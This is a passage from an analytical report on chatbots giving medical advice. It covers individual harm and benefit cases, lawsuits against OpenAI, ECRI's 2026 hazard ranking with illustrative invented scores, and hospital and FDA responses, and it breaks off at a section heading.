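Warren Tierney, a 37-year-old Irish father, asked ChatGPT about a sore throat. It told him that cancer was unlikely, and months later doctors found late-stage cancer of the esophagus, according to OECD's *ChatGPT's Misleading Medical Advice Delays Cancer Diagnosis* (2025). Storyboard18's *When Chatbots replace Doctors* quotes Tierney as saying that relying on the chatbot "probably cost me a couple of months". He is best placed to know whether he would otherwise have seen a doctor sooner, although people can misjudge this after bad news.

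It is much harder to tell whether the two-month delay changed his prognosis. Cancer of the esophagus often causes few symptoms until it is advanced, so doctors might have found it at the same stage even if he had gone earlier. They might also have been able to treat it before it spread. Doctors would need his scans and the dates of his symptoms to judge which is more likely, and even then they might disagree.

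The OECD's incident monitor classifies the case as harm. An AI system wrote the monitor's explanation from news coverage, and it described the harm as "indirect" but then wrote that the chatbot "directly contributed" to it. Such a label is useful for locating the case but should not count as a conclusion about what caused the harm.

### Private lawsuits over medical advice

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over transcripts that a safety body would never see. But until a court tests the evidence, a complaint is only one side's account, written to win damages. The three suits in the table involve OpenAI, and the allegations come from Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026), Quartz (2026) and Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

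| Who sued, in 2026 | Alleged advice | Alleged result | What an investigator would still need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family of Samuel Nelson, a college student (May) | Mix the sedative Xanax with kratom, a plant product with opioid-like effects | Fatal overdose | What he would have taken without the advice, and how much alcohol contributed |
| Scott Winters (July) | Rest in a recliner, and seek help only after eight to ten more episodes | Nearly fatal pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung | When the clots formed |
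| Parents of a woman with epilepsy (October) | A schedule for gradually reducing her anti-seizure medicine | Death | Whether she would have reduced it anyway, and whether the reduction led to her death |

The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* reports that the Winters suit was apparently the first to claim that a general-purpose chatbot gave harmful medical advice. That is true only if we exclude the case of Nelson, whose family had already accused OpenAI of practicing medicine without a license, though ABC15 reports that he was asking about recreational drugs. His case is borderline for this subject because a person who asks how to combine drugs safely is asking a medical question but isn't receiving or seeking treatment for an illness.

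Pain News Network's *Lawsuit Claims ChatGPT's 'Unlicensed Practice of Medicine' Led to Teen's Death* adds that ChatGPT allegedly suggested Xanax for nausea from a high dose of kratom, and that Nelson died from a combination of kratom, Xanax and alcohol. Alcohol and Xanax both slow breathing, so he might not have died without the alcohol. The chatbot could still have contributed, because bad advice can be one of several necessary causes of a death. Judging its answer also depends on whether he had mentioned alcohol.

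Winters makes two causal claims that need different evidence. He says he had symptoms of an embolism for six weeks and ChatGPT attributed them to something else. If so, the advice delayed treatment of existing clots. But according to FindLaw, one of his doctors allegedly said that sitting still in the recliner caused the embolism. In that case, the advice helped produce the clots. Both claims could be true if small clots came first and immobility led to larger ones, but his early dizziness would then support only the first claim.

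MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him* reports that OpenAI disputes Winters's broader allegations and says ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care. In response to the Nelson suit, the company called Nelson's death heartbreaking. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT doesn't replace medical care is relevant to whether Winters should have relied on it. It is a weaker answer if he can prove his allegations that ChatGPT gave him drug regimens and encouraged him to ignore relatives who wanted him to see a doctor.

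### What the states allege

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in separate state courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the attorneys general mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe, especially for children. Dangerous medical advice is one of the examples, along with help with violence, encouragement of suicide and delusions, and poor tax advice.

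The eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are closer to one set of allegations than to eight independent investigations. They also overlap with the private cases. Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, reports that Iowa's petition cites parents who say ChatGPT told their teenage son a fatal combination of drugs was safe. This appears to be the Nelson case, so anyone counting deaths from court documents could easily count the son's death twice.

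The states rely on consumer protection law, which is mainly about whether a company misled its customers. A court could find that OpenAI exaggerated ChatGPT's safety without deciding whether any particular answer injured anyone. A ruling either way would therefore not settle the medical claims.

Florida and California have brought similar cases against OpenAI. Florida's suit, filed on June 1, also alleges dangerous medical advice, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California sued in November over what its attorney general calls deceptive safety claims, according to KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

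In a statement quoted at length in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied to the eight states that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect and that it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. The statement addresses the claims about children but not the accuracy of medical answers to adults, though most of the people in the medical cases are adults.

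Claims about suicide and delusions need to be counted separately from claims about medical advice. They mostly concern people who turned to a chatbot for company or conversation, and they usually allege that it encouraged a dangerous state of mind over weeks, whereas an investigator of medical advice asks whether a dose or a level of urgency was right. The simplest way to sort the cases is by what the user wanted. Someone who asks whether to stop taking an antidepressant is asking for medical advice, even if the conversation later turns to suicide. Some suits will still be hard to place. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) describes one over advice about treatment for a man's mental health struggles.

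### When a clinician relied on the chatbot

In all of these cases, the patient consulted the chatbot. If a clinician consults it, the investigator has to examine both the clinician's judgments and the chatbot's. Seugling (2026), in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*, describes the argument, made in a paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's add to each other instead of canceling out.

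Suppose a doctor suspects pneumonia in a patient who has a clot in the lung. She types in the cough and the fever but leaves out the swollen leg, and the chatbot's answer supports her diagnosis. The answer may be reasonable given what she entered, but it may also keep her from reconsidering. Her notes and orders from before she used the chatbot can show whether she had already settled on pneumonia. If she had, and would have prescribed the same treatment anyway, the chatbot made no difference to the patient's care. If she had planned to order a scan and then decided against it after reading the answer, the chatbot's contribution would be much easier to establish.

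Hospitals have an advantage in judging whether a chatbot harmed a patient because their record systems log the times of orders and notes. These logs help only if the hospital also keeps the conversation with the chatbot, and they don't record chatbot use on a doctor's own phone.

### Patients whom chatbots helped

The same five questions apply to a story that a chatbot saved someone. In January 2026, CBC's *‘Please don’t let me die’* (2026) reported that Ashleigh Ronald had consulted AI during a seven-hour wait in a Calgary emergency room. ChatGPT told her that she probably had diabetic ketoacidosis and needed fluids and insulin. She used the answer to press the nurses for treatment, and tests confirmed the diagnosis. *When AI Reassures the Dying* (rawveg, 2026) uses her story to introduce the problem of chatbots making emergencies sound less urgent, but ChatGPT did the opposite in her case.

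ChatGPT's diagnosis was correct, but it had strong evidence to go on. Ronald has type 1 diabetes, her insulin pump had failed that morning and her blood sugar was rising. The hospital had already taken initial laboratory tests when she consulted ChatGPT, so its staff would probably have made the diagnosis anyway. The likely benefit was earlier treatment, but only the hospital's records could show how much earlier.

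The evidence that a chatbot helped is stronger in other cases. Phoebe Tesoriere, a 23-year-old from Cardiff, entered her symptoms into ChatGPT after years of misdiagnoses, and it suggested hereditary spastic paraplegia, a disease that stiffens and weakens the legs. Genetic testing confirmed the diagnosis, according to the OECD's *ChatGPT Aids in Correct Diagnosis of Rare Disease* (2026). Those years of misdiagnoses suggest that she would have waited longer for the right one without the chatbot. But no treatment yet stops the disease, so the main benefit may be an explanation rather than better health.

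Asia Business Daily's *Distrust in Doctor's Diagnosis* describes a man named Kalan, whose symptoms an AI chatbot suggested might be Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can paralyze the muscles used for breathing. He went straight to an emergency room, where staff confirmed the diagnosis and transferred him to another hospital for emergency treatment. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Bethany Crystal asked ChatGPT about red spots on her legs. It advised immediate evaluation, and doctors found an autoimmune disorder that can cause dangerous bleeding. She says that without the chatbot's insistent advice, she may not have reached the emergency room in time.

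These stories also reach the public selectively. A person whom a chatbot frightens into an unnecessary emergency visit has little to tell a reporter, and companies choose which stories to publish. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT helped Jason Aten recognize a medical emergency* (2026) is a success story on the company's own site about a journalist with heart failure. It may be entirely accurate, but OpenAI has no reason to publish the failures beside it.

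### Why the cases cannot give a rate

The cases show that people act on chatbots' medical answers in ways that affect their health. A chatbot probably contributed to serious harm in the bromide case and probably helped in Kalan's case. Testers can also take ideas from the cases, such as a chemistry question with a hidden dietary purpose, or a long conversation in which the advice to see a doctor disappears. But most of the cases involve models from 2025 or earlier, so testers need to check whether current models behave the same way.

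The number of known cases, like the number of incident reports, is almost useless for estimating how often chatbots harm patients. Journalists and lawyers pick the most dramatic cases, and doctors publish the unusual ones. Dividing the known cases by ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users would give a reassuringly low rate, but that rate would mainly reflect how rarely cases become public.

Chatbots have so many users that some will fall seriously ill or die soon after a conversation by coincidence. More than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week. If one in 2,000 of them has a pulmonary embolism in a given year, that is 150,000 people a year, or nearly 3,000 in the week after they asked, even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone. Some of those people would have described symptoms and received a reassuring answer, and their cases would look alarming. Others would have gone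 to the hospital because ChatGPT told them to.

To estimate how often chatbots harm patients, researchers would have to choose conversations before knowing how they turned out, follow the users, and compare them with similar people who didn't use a chatbot. Trials do this on a small scale, but lawyers and journalists start with the outcome and then examine the conversations that preceded it.

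## Ranking chatbot misuse against other hazards

Nobody knows how often chatbots harm patients, but ECRI put chatbot misuse at the top of its hazard list for 2026, four places above tubing mistakes that are known to have killed people. ECRI's staff and advisers choose the order by judging which problems most need attention in the coming year, not by counting injuries, so a problem can reach the top before anyone has shown that it hurt a patient.

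### How ECRI makes its list

ECRI has published the list since 2008 and makes it in three stages.

1. ECRI's engineers, scientists, clinicians and safety analysts nominate hazards. They draw on their own work, such as investigating incidents, testing devices, observing hospitals and talking to clinicians, buyers and suppliers. They also consider thousands of reports from ECRI's reporting network and its patient safety organization.
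2. Professionals from across ECRI and outside advisers review the nominations, and each of them votes for ten.
3. An internal committee examines the votes, debates the merits of each topic and chooses the final ten.

ECRI described the vote and the committee when it published the 2023 list. Its account of the 2026 list is shorter and doesn't mention a committee, but the procedure is probably much the same. ECRI doesn't name the outside advisers or give the number of voters in either account. It explains how it chooses the ten hazards but not how it ranks them, which matters because the list is best known for its first entry.

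ECRI names six factors that it weighs. The last column of the table applies them to chatbots, using evidence from the earlier sections.

| Factor | What ECRI asks | Chatbot misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Could the hazard cause serious injury or death? | Yes, if someone follows bad advice in an emergency |
| Frequency | How likely is it, and does it occur often? | Unsafe answers are common enough to measure, but nobody knows the rate of injuries. |
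| Breadth | Could it affect many facilities or a great number of people? | Hundreds of millions of people ask chatbots about health. |
| Insidiousness | Is it hard to recognize, and could it cause further errors first? | A fluent wrong answer looks like a right one. |
| Public profile | Will it attract publicity or the attention of regulators? | It already has. |
| Preventability | Can people take practical steps now, or would awareness help? | Partly. Users can check answers, but they miss many errors. |

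A hazard must be preventable to some degree to make ECRI's list, however deadly it is. Any one of the other five factors can then be enough to include it, so a rare problem with a simple remedy might qualify. ECRI says its ten hazards are not necessarily the most frequent or the most severe.

Only generic hazards qualify, so if one model of insulin pump has a fault, ECRI issues an alert about that model instead.

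### AI on the lists since 2021

AI has appeared on five of the last six lists, according to ECRI's *Artificial Intelligence Healthcare Resource Hub*, each time as a different problem.

| List | AI hazard | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Diagnostic imaging software that may misrepresent some groups of patients | 8 |
| 2022 | AI reconstruction that can distort medical images | 7 |
| 2023 | None | – |
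| 2024 | Insufficient governance of AI in medical technologies | 5 |
| 2025 | Risks with AI-enabled health technologies | 1 |
| 2026 | Misuse of AI chatbots in healthcare | 1 |

ECRI's AI entries rose from fifth place to first, but they covered different problems each year, so the rise does not show that a single danger grew. In 2024 ECRI worried that hospitals were adopting AI faster than they were making rules for it. The 2025 entry was much broader, and ECRI's *Artificial intelligence tops 2025 health technology hazards list* mentions imaging, diagnosis, documentation and appointment scheduling. The 2026 entry covers products that their makers never offered for medical care. According to the Betsy Lehman Center, Rob Schluth of ECRI's device safety team said in a webinar that the top hazard isn't even a medical device.

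The broad 2025 entry is missing from the 2026 list, but hospitals may not have solved the problem. ECRI warns that most hazards persist after they leave the list.

Chatbot misuse also overlaps with other hazards ECRI has ranked. Burns from electrosurgery were eighth on the 2023 list, and burns from one type of electrode were seventh in 2024. ECRI had therefore already ranked this danger twice when it asked a chatbot where to put a return electrode. A chatbot that recommends poor supplies adds to the third hazard on the 2026 list, substandard and falsified products. This overlap probably moves chatbot misuse up the ranking, because a product that will answer questions about anything can contribute to almost any other hazard.

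ECRI had not published a 2027 list by early December 2026, which is not unusual. The 2025 list came out on December 4, 2024, according to Advisory Board's *ECRI names the 10 biggest health technology hazards for 2025*, but the 2026 list did not appear until January 2026. Chatbots' place in the next ranking is hard to predict, since newer models make fewer errors but more people use them.

### The other list with AI at the top

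ECRI and its affiliate, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, publish a separate list of patient safety concerns each March. It covers anything that endangers patients, including staff shortages, falling vaccination rates and the loss of rural hospitals. "Navigating the AI Diagnostic Dilemma" ranked first in 2026, after weak AI governance ranked second in 2025.

That entry covers care organizations' use of AI to interpret symptoms and clinical data. The AI can be a chatbot, but it can also be software that a regulator has cleared for reading scans. ECRI's *AI use in diagnostic care* calls for balance, because some of these tools could make diagnosis faster and more accurate. The list's sources include research literature, safety events and clients' requests for research. Healthcare Innovation's *AI for Diagnostics Tops ECRI’s Patient Safety Challenge List* (2026) also names the views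 of senior health executives as a source.

ECRI ranked AI first twice in 2026, but the two rankings do not confirm each other. They concern different uses of AI, and the same organization produced both, partly from the same data.

### How formal risk scoring differs

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. A manufacturer applies the standard to one product at a time. The manufacturer sets criteria for acceptable risk in advance, describes the product's intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and lists the situations in which the product could hurt someone. It then estimates each risk and reduces those that are too high, preferably through safer design, then through protective features, and lastly through warnings or training. If a risk is still too high and further reduction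 isn't practicable, the manufacturer must weigh it against the product's benefits. After launch, the manufacturer keeps collecting information and revises the analysis.

ECRI compares very different technologies. ISO 14971 does not cover such comparisons, but it is stricter in requiring the probability of harm, not of error. As an example with invented numbers, suppose people ask a chatbot 100,000 urgent questions and 3% of the answers are unsafe. If half of the people who get those 3,000 answers act on them, and one in 100 of those suffers serious harm, 15 people are seriously harmed. Written tests give some idea of how many answers are unsafe, but nobody knows how many people who follow unsafe answers come to harm.

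Under the standard, a manufacturer that cannot estimate the probability of harm must list the possible consequences and use those to evaluate the risk. ECRI's approach to chatbots is closer to this than to estimating probabilities. Manufacturers do not have to take any of these steps for a chatbot that is not a medical device.

Engineers and hospitals use failure mode and effects analysis to find weak points in a design or procedure. A team lists the ways each step can fail and uses its judgment to score each failure, usually from 1 to 10, on severity (how bad the effect would be), occurrence (how often the failure happens), and detection (how hard it is to catch in time). The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, works on the failures with the highest numbers first, and scores them again after making changes.

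The detection score resembles ECRI's insidiousness criterion, but the method has no score for publicity. Its main weakness is that multiplying the scores makes rough judgments look precise. A rare failure that is nearly always fatal might get 10 × 2 × 5 = 100, the same total as a much milder but more common one scored 4 × 5 × 5. Car manufacturers' 2019 handbook on the method replaced multiplication with a table that gives more weight to severity. Many teams that still multiply treat any very high severity score as urgent, whatever the total.

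### A worked example with invented scores

Tubing misconnections, fifth on ECRI's list, happen because many medical lines use the same screw-on fitting, called a Luer lock. A nurse can therefore connect liquid food to an intravenous line by mistake, and patients have died this way. Manufacturers sell connectors that fit only one kind of line, such as ENFit for feeding tubes and NRFit for epidurals, but US hospitals have been slow to adopt them.

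ECRI has published no scores, so the ones below are invented, and another person could defend different ones. They run from 1 to 10, and a higher score always moves a hazard up the list. A high preventability score means a good remedy is available.

| Factor | Chatbot misuse | Tubing misconnections | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 6 | 10 | Many wrong answers do little damage, but liquid food in a vein can kill. |
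| Frequency | 7 | 3 | Unsafe answers are much more common than misconnections. |
| Breadth | 9 | 6 | People use chatbots at home as well as in hospitals. |
| Insidiousness | 8 | 6 | A nurse can trace a tube by hand to see where it goes. |
| Public profile | 9 | 3 | Chatbots get far more press coverage. |
| Preventability | 4 | 9 | Safer connectors exist, while users can only check a chatbot's answers. |
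| Total | 43 | 37 | |

With these scores, chatbot misuse ranks first, as it does on ECRI's list. The order depends on which other factors the committee counts and how heavily it weights them. For example, we can add a seventh score for documented deaths, giving tubing 9 and chatbots 2. The chatbot score is low because lawsuits allege deaths that no court has yet attributed to a chatbot.

| Rule | Chatbot misuse | Tubing misconnections |
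|---|---|---|
| All six factors count equally | 43 | 37 |
| Public profile counts double | 52 | 40 |
| Public profile does not count | 34 | 34 |
| Documented deaths count as a seventh factor | 45 | 46 |
| Documented deaths count double | 47 | 55 |

In this example, chatbots' entire lead comes from publicity, and counting documented deaths puts tubing first. Readers therefore need the weights as well as the list of factors to understand a ranking. The example does not show that publicity decided ECRI's ranking, because I chose scores that would make the result close.

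Failure mode analysis, which multiplies three scores, puts chatbots further ahead. With severity, frequency and insidiousness standing in for those scores, chatbot misuse gets 6 × 7 × 8 = 336 and tubing gets 10 × 3 × 6 = 180. These frequency scores are based on the number of errors. If they were based on the number of injured patients, the chatbot score might fall from 7 to 2 and the tubing score from 3 to 2, and tubing would lead by 120 to 96.

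A hazard with a lower score is sometimes the better one to work on first. If safer connectors cut the frequency score for tubing from 3 to 1, the product of its scores would fall from 180 to 60. If training made chatbot errors slightly easier to catch, cutting their detection score from 8 to 7, the chatbot product would fall only from 336 to 294. ECRI's rule is that an engineering solution that eliminates a hazard is always better than training that can only warn of it, and ISO 14971 sets the same order of preference.

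### Objections to the ranking

Publicity is the hardest of ECRI's factors to defend. In its account of the 2023 list, ECRI described a similar factor as the potential for reputational harm. That potential gives a hospital's executives a reason to act, but it doesn't measure the danger to patients. Under ECRI's rules, a preventable problem could qualify on publicity alone. The factor could also be circular, because ECRI ranked AI first in 2025 and the resulting news coverage could have raised the topic's public profile for 2026.

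The public profile factor is useful in one way, because it includes attention from regulators and accrediting bodies, which hospitals have to prepare for. Chatbots would probably have made the list without it, since a huge number of people use them and their errors are hard to spot, but it is unclear whether they would have ranked first. ECRI could answer that by publishing the ranking with and without public profile.

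ECRI publishes its criteria, but not the votes, scores or weights. Readers therefore can't tell how far chatbots ranked ahead of the second-place hazard, "digital darkness", ECRI's name for a sudden loss of electronic systems. Only members can read the full report, which ECRI says contains more detail on each hazard and recommendations for reducing the risks. That would help a hospital respond to the hazards but would not explain their order.

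ECRI is more open with manufacturers when it evaluates individual devices. According to its *Independent Device Evaluation*, ECRI applies the same test method to every product, lets participating suppliers comment on the method, and has clinicians and manufacturers review the results before publication. ECRI mentions no comparable step for the chatbots it tested for the hazard list.

None of the six factors measures benefit. For most hazards this doesn't matter, because nobody gains from a misconnected tube or dirty water in a sterilizer. But the same chatbot can mislead one patient and help another. ECRI acknowledges that chatbots can provide valuable assistance, and its experts suggested using them for brainstorming, background information and explanations of complex topics, as Blum reports.

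ECRI's ranking leaves out the benefits of chatbots. The boundary between use and misuse is too unclear to justify this on the grounds that ECRI ranked only misuse, which has no benefits to weigh. ECRI advises caution whenever an answer could influence patient care, and this includes the cases in which chatbots do the most good, such as sending a woman with a dangerous bleeding disorder to the emergency room. The omission is tolerable in a list that hospitals use to identify hazards, but it makes the list a poor guide for a patient deciding whether to consult a chatbot.

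### ECRI's commercial interest

ECRI sells help with the problems it warns about. Shortly before the 2026 list came out, ECRI advised hospitals to use its "alerts, evaluations, and consulting services" to put the hazards in context. ProPublica's *Emergency Care Research Institute* shows revenue of $80.4 million in 2024, 97% of it from program services and none from donations. That tax category can include government contracts as well as sales to hospitals, so the figure doesn't show how much ECRI earns from hospitals.

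ECRI has unusually strict safeguards against influence from suppliers. Its *Conflict of Interest* says that ECRI accepts no grants, gifts or consulting work from device or drug companies and no advertising from anyone. Employees may not own shares in those companies, and ECRI checks their federal tax returns to make sure. The rules date from 1971, and the published summary does not mention AI companies. ECRI should add them, since an employee with shares in Microsoft or Google's parent company now has a financial interest in how ECRI ranks chatbots.

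These rules keep suppliers from buying a favorable judgment. They don't remove ECRI's incentive to make hazards sound urgent so that hospitals will pay for its advice. Because that incentive applies to all ten hazards, it does more to explain why ECRI promotes the list than why it ranked chatbots first. Still, many hospitals want help with AI, and an alarming entry about AI probably helps sell more advice than one about water quality.

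ECRI has come to depend more on this work since it published the ranking. In April 2026 it spun off its purchasing and recall management businesses into a new company, Staritas, and ECRI's *About Us* says it now concentrates on safety and on assessing technology. It has also won an FDA contract for work on AI devices. These events could not have affected a list published in January, but they give readers more reason to want the scores behind the next one.

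### Should a warning wait for deaths?

ECRI had little direct evidence of injuries when it ranked chatbot misuse first. It first appealed specifically for reports of AI errors seven months later, in August 2026. At a webcast on AI risks, 7% of attendees told ECRI that they knew of incidents at their workplaces in which AI might have played a part, including some that hurt nobody. Like ECRI's August survey, that figure covers AI of every kind and may overrepresent people who have seen errors.

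Critics can reasonably object to placing this hazard above one with documented deaths, but if safety bodies wait for deaths before issuing a warning, they fail to protect the first people who die. Waiting would be especially unwise with chatbots because most reporting systems have no category for them, so the official count of deaths could stay near zero for years even if their use regularly led to deaths.

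ECRI has the better argument about whether to issue a warning. Its argument for ranking chatbot misuse first is weaker, because the same reasoning would support a high rank for almost any popular new technology whose harms nobody has measured. A warning that doesn't depend on injuries also needs some other condition for withdrawing it, and ECRI has not said what evidence would change its mind. It could, for example, promise to lower the rank if current models answered its own test questions safely two years in a row.

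### What first place means

ECRI's experts ranked chatbot misuse first because they think it is the technology hazard that most deserves attention in 2026 and that people can do something about it now. The ranking is an informed opinion from an organization with long experience of how medical technology goes wrong. It doesn't mean that chatbots injure more patients than cyberattacks or badly cleaned instruments do, or that hospitals should ban chatbots.

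ECRI ranked the misuse of chatbots first on its 2026 list of technology hazards, but the headline of Wicklund (2026), *Dangerous AI Chatbots Top ECRI's 2026 List of Tech Hazards*, describes the chatbots themselves as dangerous. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said that chatbots had not "suddenly turned dangerous". He was worried that people stop questioning an answer once it feels helpful and definitive.

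A hospital does not have to follow ECRI's order. ECRI says not every hazard applies to every facility, and it encourages readers to apply the same factors to their own circumstances. A hospital that still uses Luer connectors for tube feeding should probably replace them before it writes a chatbot policy. A telephone advice service has no feeding tubes to misconnect, so it should start with the chatbots its nurses and callers use.

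## Responding to the hazard in hospitals and in law

Each hospital has to decide which chatbots its staff may use and for what. A recall notice for an infusion pump lists the affected pumps and what to do with them. ECRI's warning about chatbots could not work that way, because nobody has recalled ChatGPT and staff can open it on their own phones. In its announcement of the 2026 list, ECRI advises hospitals to set up AI governance committees, train clinicians and regularly audit their AI tools.

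The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, gave more detailed advice in September 2025. It published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. The guidance is voluntary and covers governance, privacy, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, risk and bias, and training. It is not limited to medical devices, so a hospital can apply it to a general-purpose chatbot. Hospitals that follow both sets of advice must still decide which uses to allow, such as whether a nurse may ask ChatGPT where to put an electrode.

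### Finding out what staff use

Network logs show which chatbot sites people open on hospital computers, but not on phones using mobile data. They can also miss chatbots built into other products, such as office software or the patient record system, where a supplier may have added one in a routine update.

Staff can supply the missing information if they don't fear punishment. An anonymous survey should ask what people last used a chatbot for, because asking whether they "use AI" produces figures as vague as the American Medical Association's 81%. Real prompts are even more informative. At the VA, inspectors learned more about chatbot use from prompts that staff had shared in an app than from the safety reporting system.

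Patients also bring chatbot advice into the hospital, and no staff policy covers patients' use of chatbots. A nurse taking a history could ask whether a chatbot suggested any change to the patient's medicines, as nurses already ask about supplements.

### Banning chatbots or supplying one

Banning chatbots costs a hospital little and protects patients' privacy. If a nurse pastes a patient's details into a personal chatbot account, the hospital may be breaking US health privacy law, because it has no contract with the chatbot's maker that covers the data. But a ban is hard to enforce on phones, and it gives staff a reason to hide errors involving chatbots, which safety bodies need to hear about.

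An approved chatbot allows the hospital to keep the conversations, record which model produced them and sign a data contract. But staff may treat approval for one task as approval for every task.

Most hospitals should supply a chatbot if someone has time to read a sample of the conversations. A clinic with no one to do this would do better to limit chatbots to work that doesn't affect care, such as drafting job advertisements.

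A hospital's contract with its vendor matters as much as its choice of product. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) suggests terms for companies that build on someone else's model, including control over versions, notice of updates, audit rights and a plan for incidents. A hospital should ask for the same terms. Without notice of updates, it could unknowingly use a different model from the one it tested.

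### Permitted tasks and the checks on them

ECRI advises users to always verify a chatbot's answer with a knowledgeable source. This advice is sound but vague, and a busy doctor may think rereading a fluent answer counts as verifying it. A hospital's rule should name the source for each task. The table is an example of such a rule, not a quotation from ECRI or the Joint Commission.

| Task | Permitted? | What the reviewer must check |
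|---|---|---|
| Drafting a leaflet about a procedure | Yes | A clinician reads the whole leaflet before any patient gets it. |
| Summarizing a patient's record | Yes, in the hospital's account | Medicines, doses, allergies and every "no history of", each against the record |
| Checking a drug dose | Only after the prescriber has chosen one | The pharmacy's reference, with the patient's weight and kidney function |
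| Listing possible suppliers of gloves | Yes | Whether the product is lawfully on the market, and whether anyone has recalled it |
| Placing a return electrode | No | – |
| Deciding how urgently a patient needs care | No | – |

The question about the electrode is off the list because the only adequate check is to read the manufacturer's instructions, and a nurse who does that no longer needs the chatbot. Any other task is excluded for the same reason if checking the answer takes as long as finding it directly. Urgent decisions are also off the list because staff may have no time to check.

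The prescriber should choose a dose before asking the chatbot and not mention it in the question. Everett and colleagues found that a chatbot that has seen a doctor's answer tends to repeat it, so its agreement would be little evidence that the dose is right.

### Auditing answers and suspending use

Random samples of conversations can reveal errors that nobody reports, but small samples are slow to show that a chatbot has become worse. Suppose the share of unsafe answers rises from 1% to 3% after the maker replaces the model. A hospital that grades 100 conversations a month, and investigates if it finds at least four unsafe answers, would have only about a 35% chance of noticing the change in a given month. With 500 conversations and a threshold of ten, the chance would be about 93%. Either rule would give a false alarm in 2% to 3% of months. Grading the larger sample would take a clinician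 25 hours a month at three minutes per conversation.

It takes less work to put a fixed set of questions to the chatbot every night and have a person read only the answers that changed in substance. Innolitics has proposed nightly tests to catch a supplier that changes a device's model without notice. Such tests would detect a new model quickly, but not a change in what staff ask, so a hospital still needs some random sampling. The audit should also record whether staff followed the answers.

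Someone must be able to suspend the chatbot at any hour, so the decision cannot wait for a monthly committee meeting. The hospital should name that person and a deputy, at least one of whom had no part in buying the product. It should also write down in advance what triggers a suspension, such as a potentially lethal answer that the chatbot repeats when asked again, or a model change that the maker did not announce. Suspending one task will often be enough. For example, a hospital that finds bad dosing answers can block dosing questions and keep using the chatbot for leaflets.

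### What product changes could do

ECRI prefers engineering solutions to training, yet most of its advice on chatbots is about education and verification. One reason is that neither ECRI nor a hospital can redesign ChatGPT, whereas a hospital can buy a safer tubing connector. In the trials, even doctors with AI training accepted planted errors, so there is little reason to think that training will be enough.

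The makers, and hospitals that set up their own versions, could do more. A chatbot could ask how quickly a headache came on before suggesting a cause, so that users wouldn't need to know which details matter. It could put "call an ambulance" in the first line, instead of offering to list the emergency signs later, as ChatGPT did with Orenstein. For doses, it could pass the numbers to a fixed algorithm, as UpDoc does. For equipment, it could answer only from the manufacturer's instructions, show the passage and decline if it finds none. A hospital's version could withhold its diagnosis until the doctor has recorded one.

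None of these changes would be as reliable as a connector that physically doesn't fit. A chatbot might retrieve the manual for the wrong generator, for example. Stricter limits can also make a chatbot refuse too many questions, including ones it could have helped with. For this reason, the FDA counts excessive refusal as a failure in its outline for testing devices. Strict limits therefore suit a hospital's chatbot better than the public ChatGPT, whose users may have no other source of advice. A hospital can send a nurse to the pharmacist when the chatbot refuses a question.

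### The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

The FDA could require changes like these for medical devices. On August 18, 2026, it published the discussion paper that contains its testing outline, but the paper has 26 questions and no rules, and the FDA leaves open whether it would need new legal powers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could take months or years. The agency published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later. Meanwhile, it made policy case by case, accepting the first plans for preapproved software changes in 2020, before Congress had authorized them. The next few clearances may therefore be a better guide to the FDA's policy than the paper.

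The paper proposes a grid for judging the risk of a software function. One axis is what the function does, and it has four levels:

- giving information without directing anyone, such as a score for the risk of future heart disease
- directing someone to act, such as telling a patient to seek emergency care
- acting under a clinician's supervision
- acting alone

The other axis is how bad the consequences could be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics gives several of the FDA's examples. Advice to use hydrocortisone on poison ivy is low on the grid. Advice on whether chest pain needs an emergency department, or on changing a dose of long-acting insulin, is high, even though the software only produces words. Software that on its own prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

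The FDA treats the line between informing and directing as a continuum and judges an answer by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" does not make a directive answer less directive. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is also considering whether functions for patients carry more risk, because patients are less able to judge an answer. It is also considering how to treat conversations that begin with general information and drift into instructions. Both questions fit the Oxford trial and the lawsuits better than a test of single answers does.

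Lenz compares the grid to ISO 14971, with the activity axis standing in for the probability of harm. It is only a rough substitute, because harm depends on how accurate the software is as well as how much supervision there is to catch its errors. An accurate program that acts alone could hurt fewer people than an unreliable one that only advises. The FDA would measure accuracy in separate tests, so a product's position on the grid indicates how much evidence to demand, not how dangerous the product is.

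#### Which functions are devices

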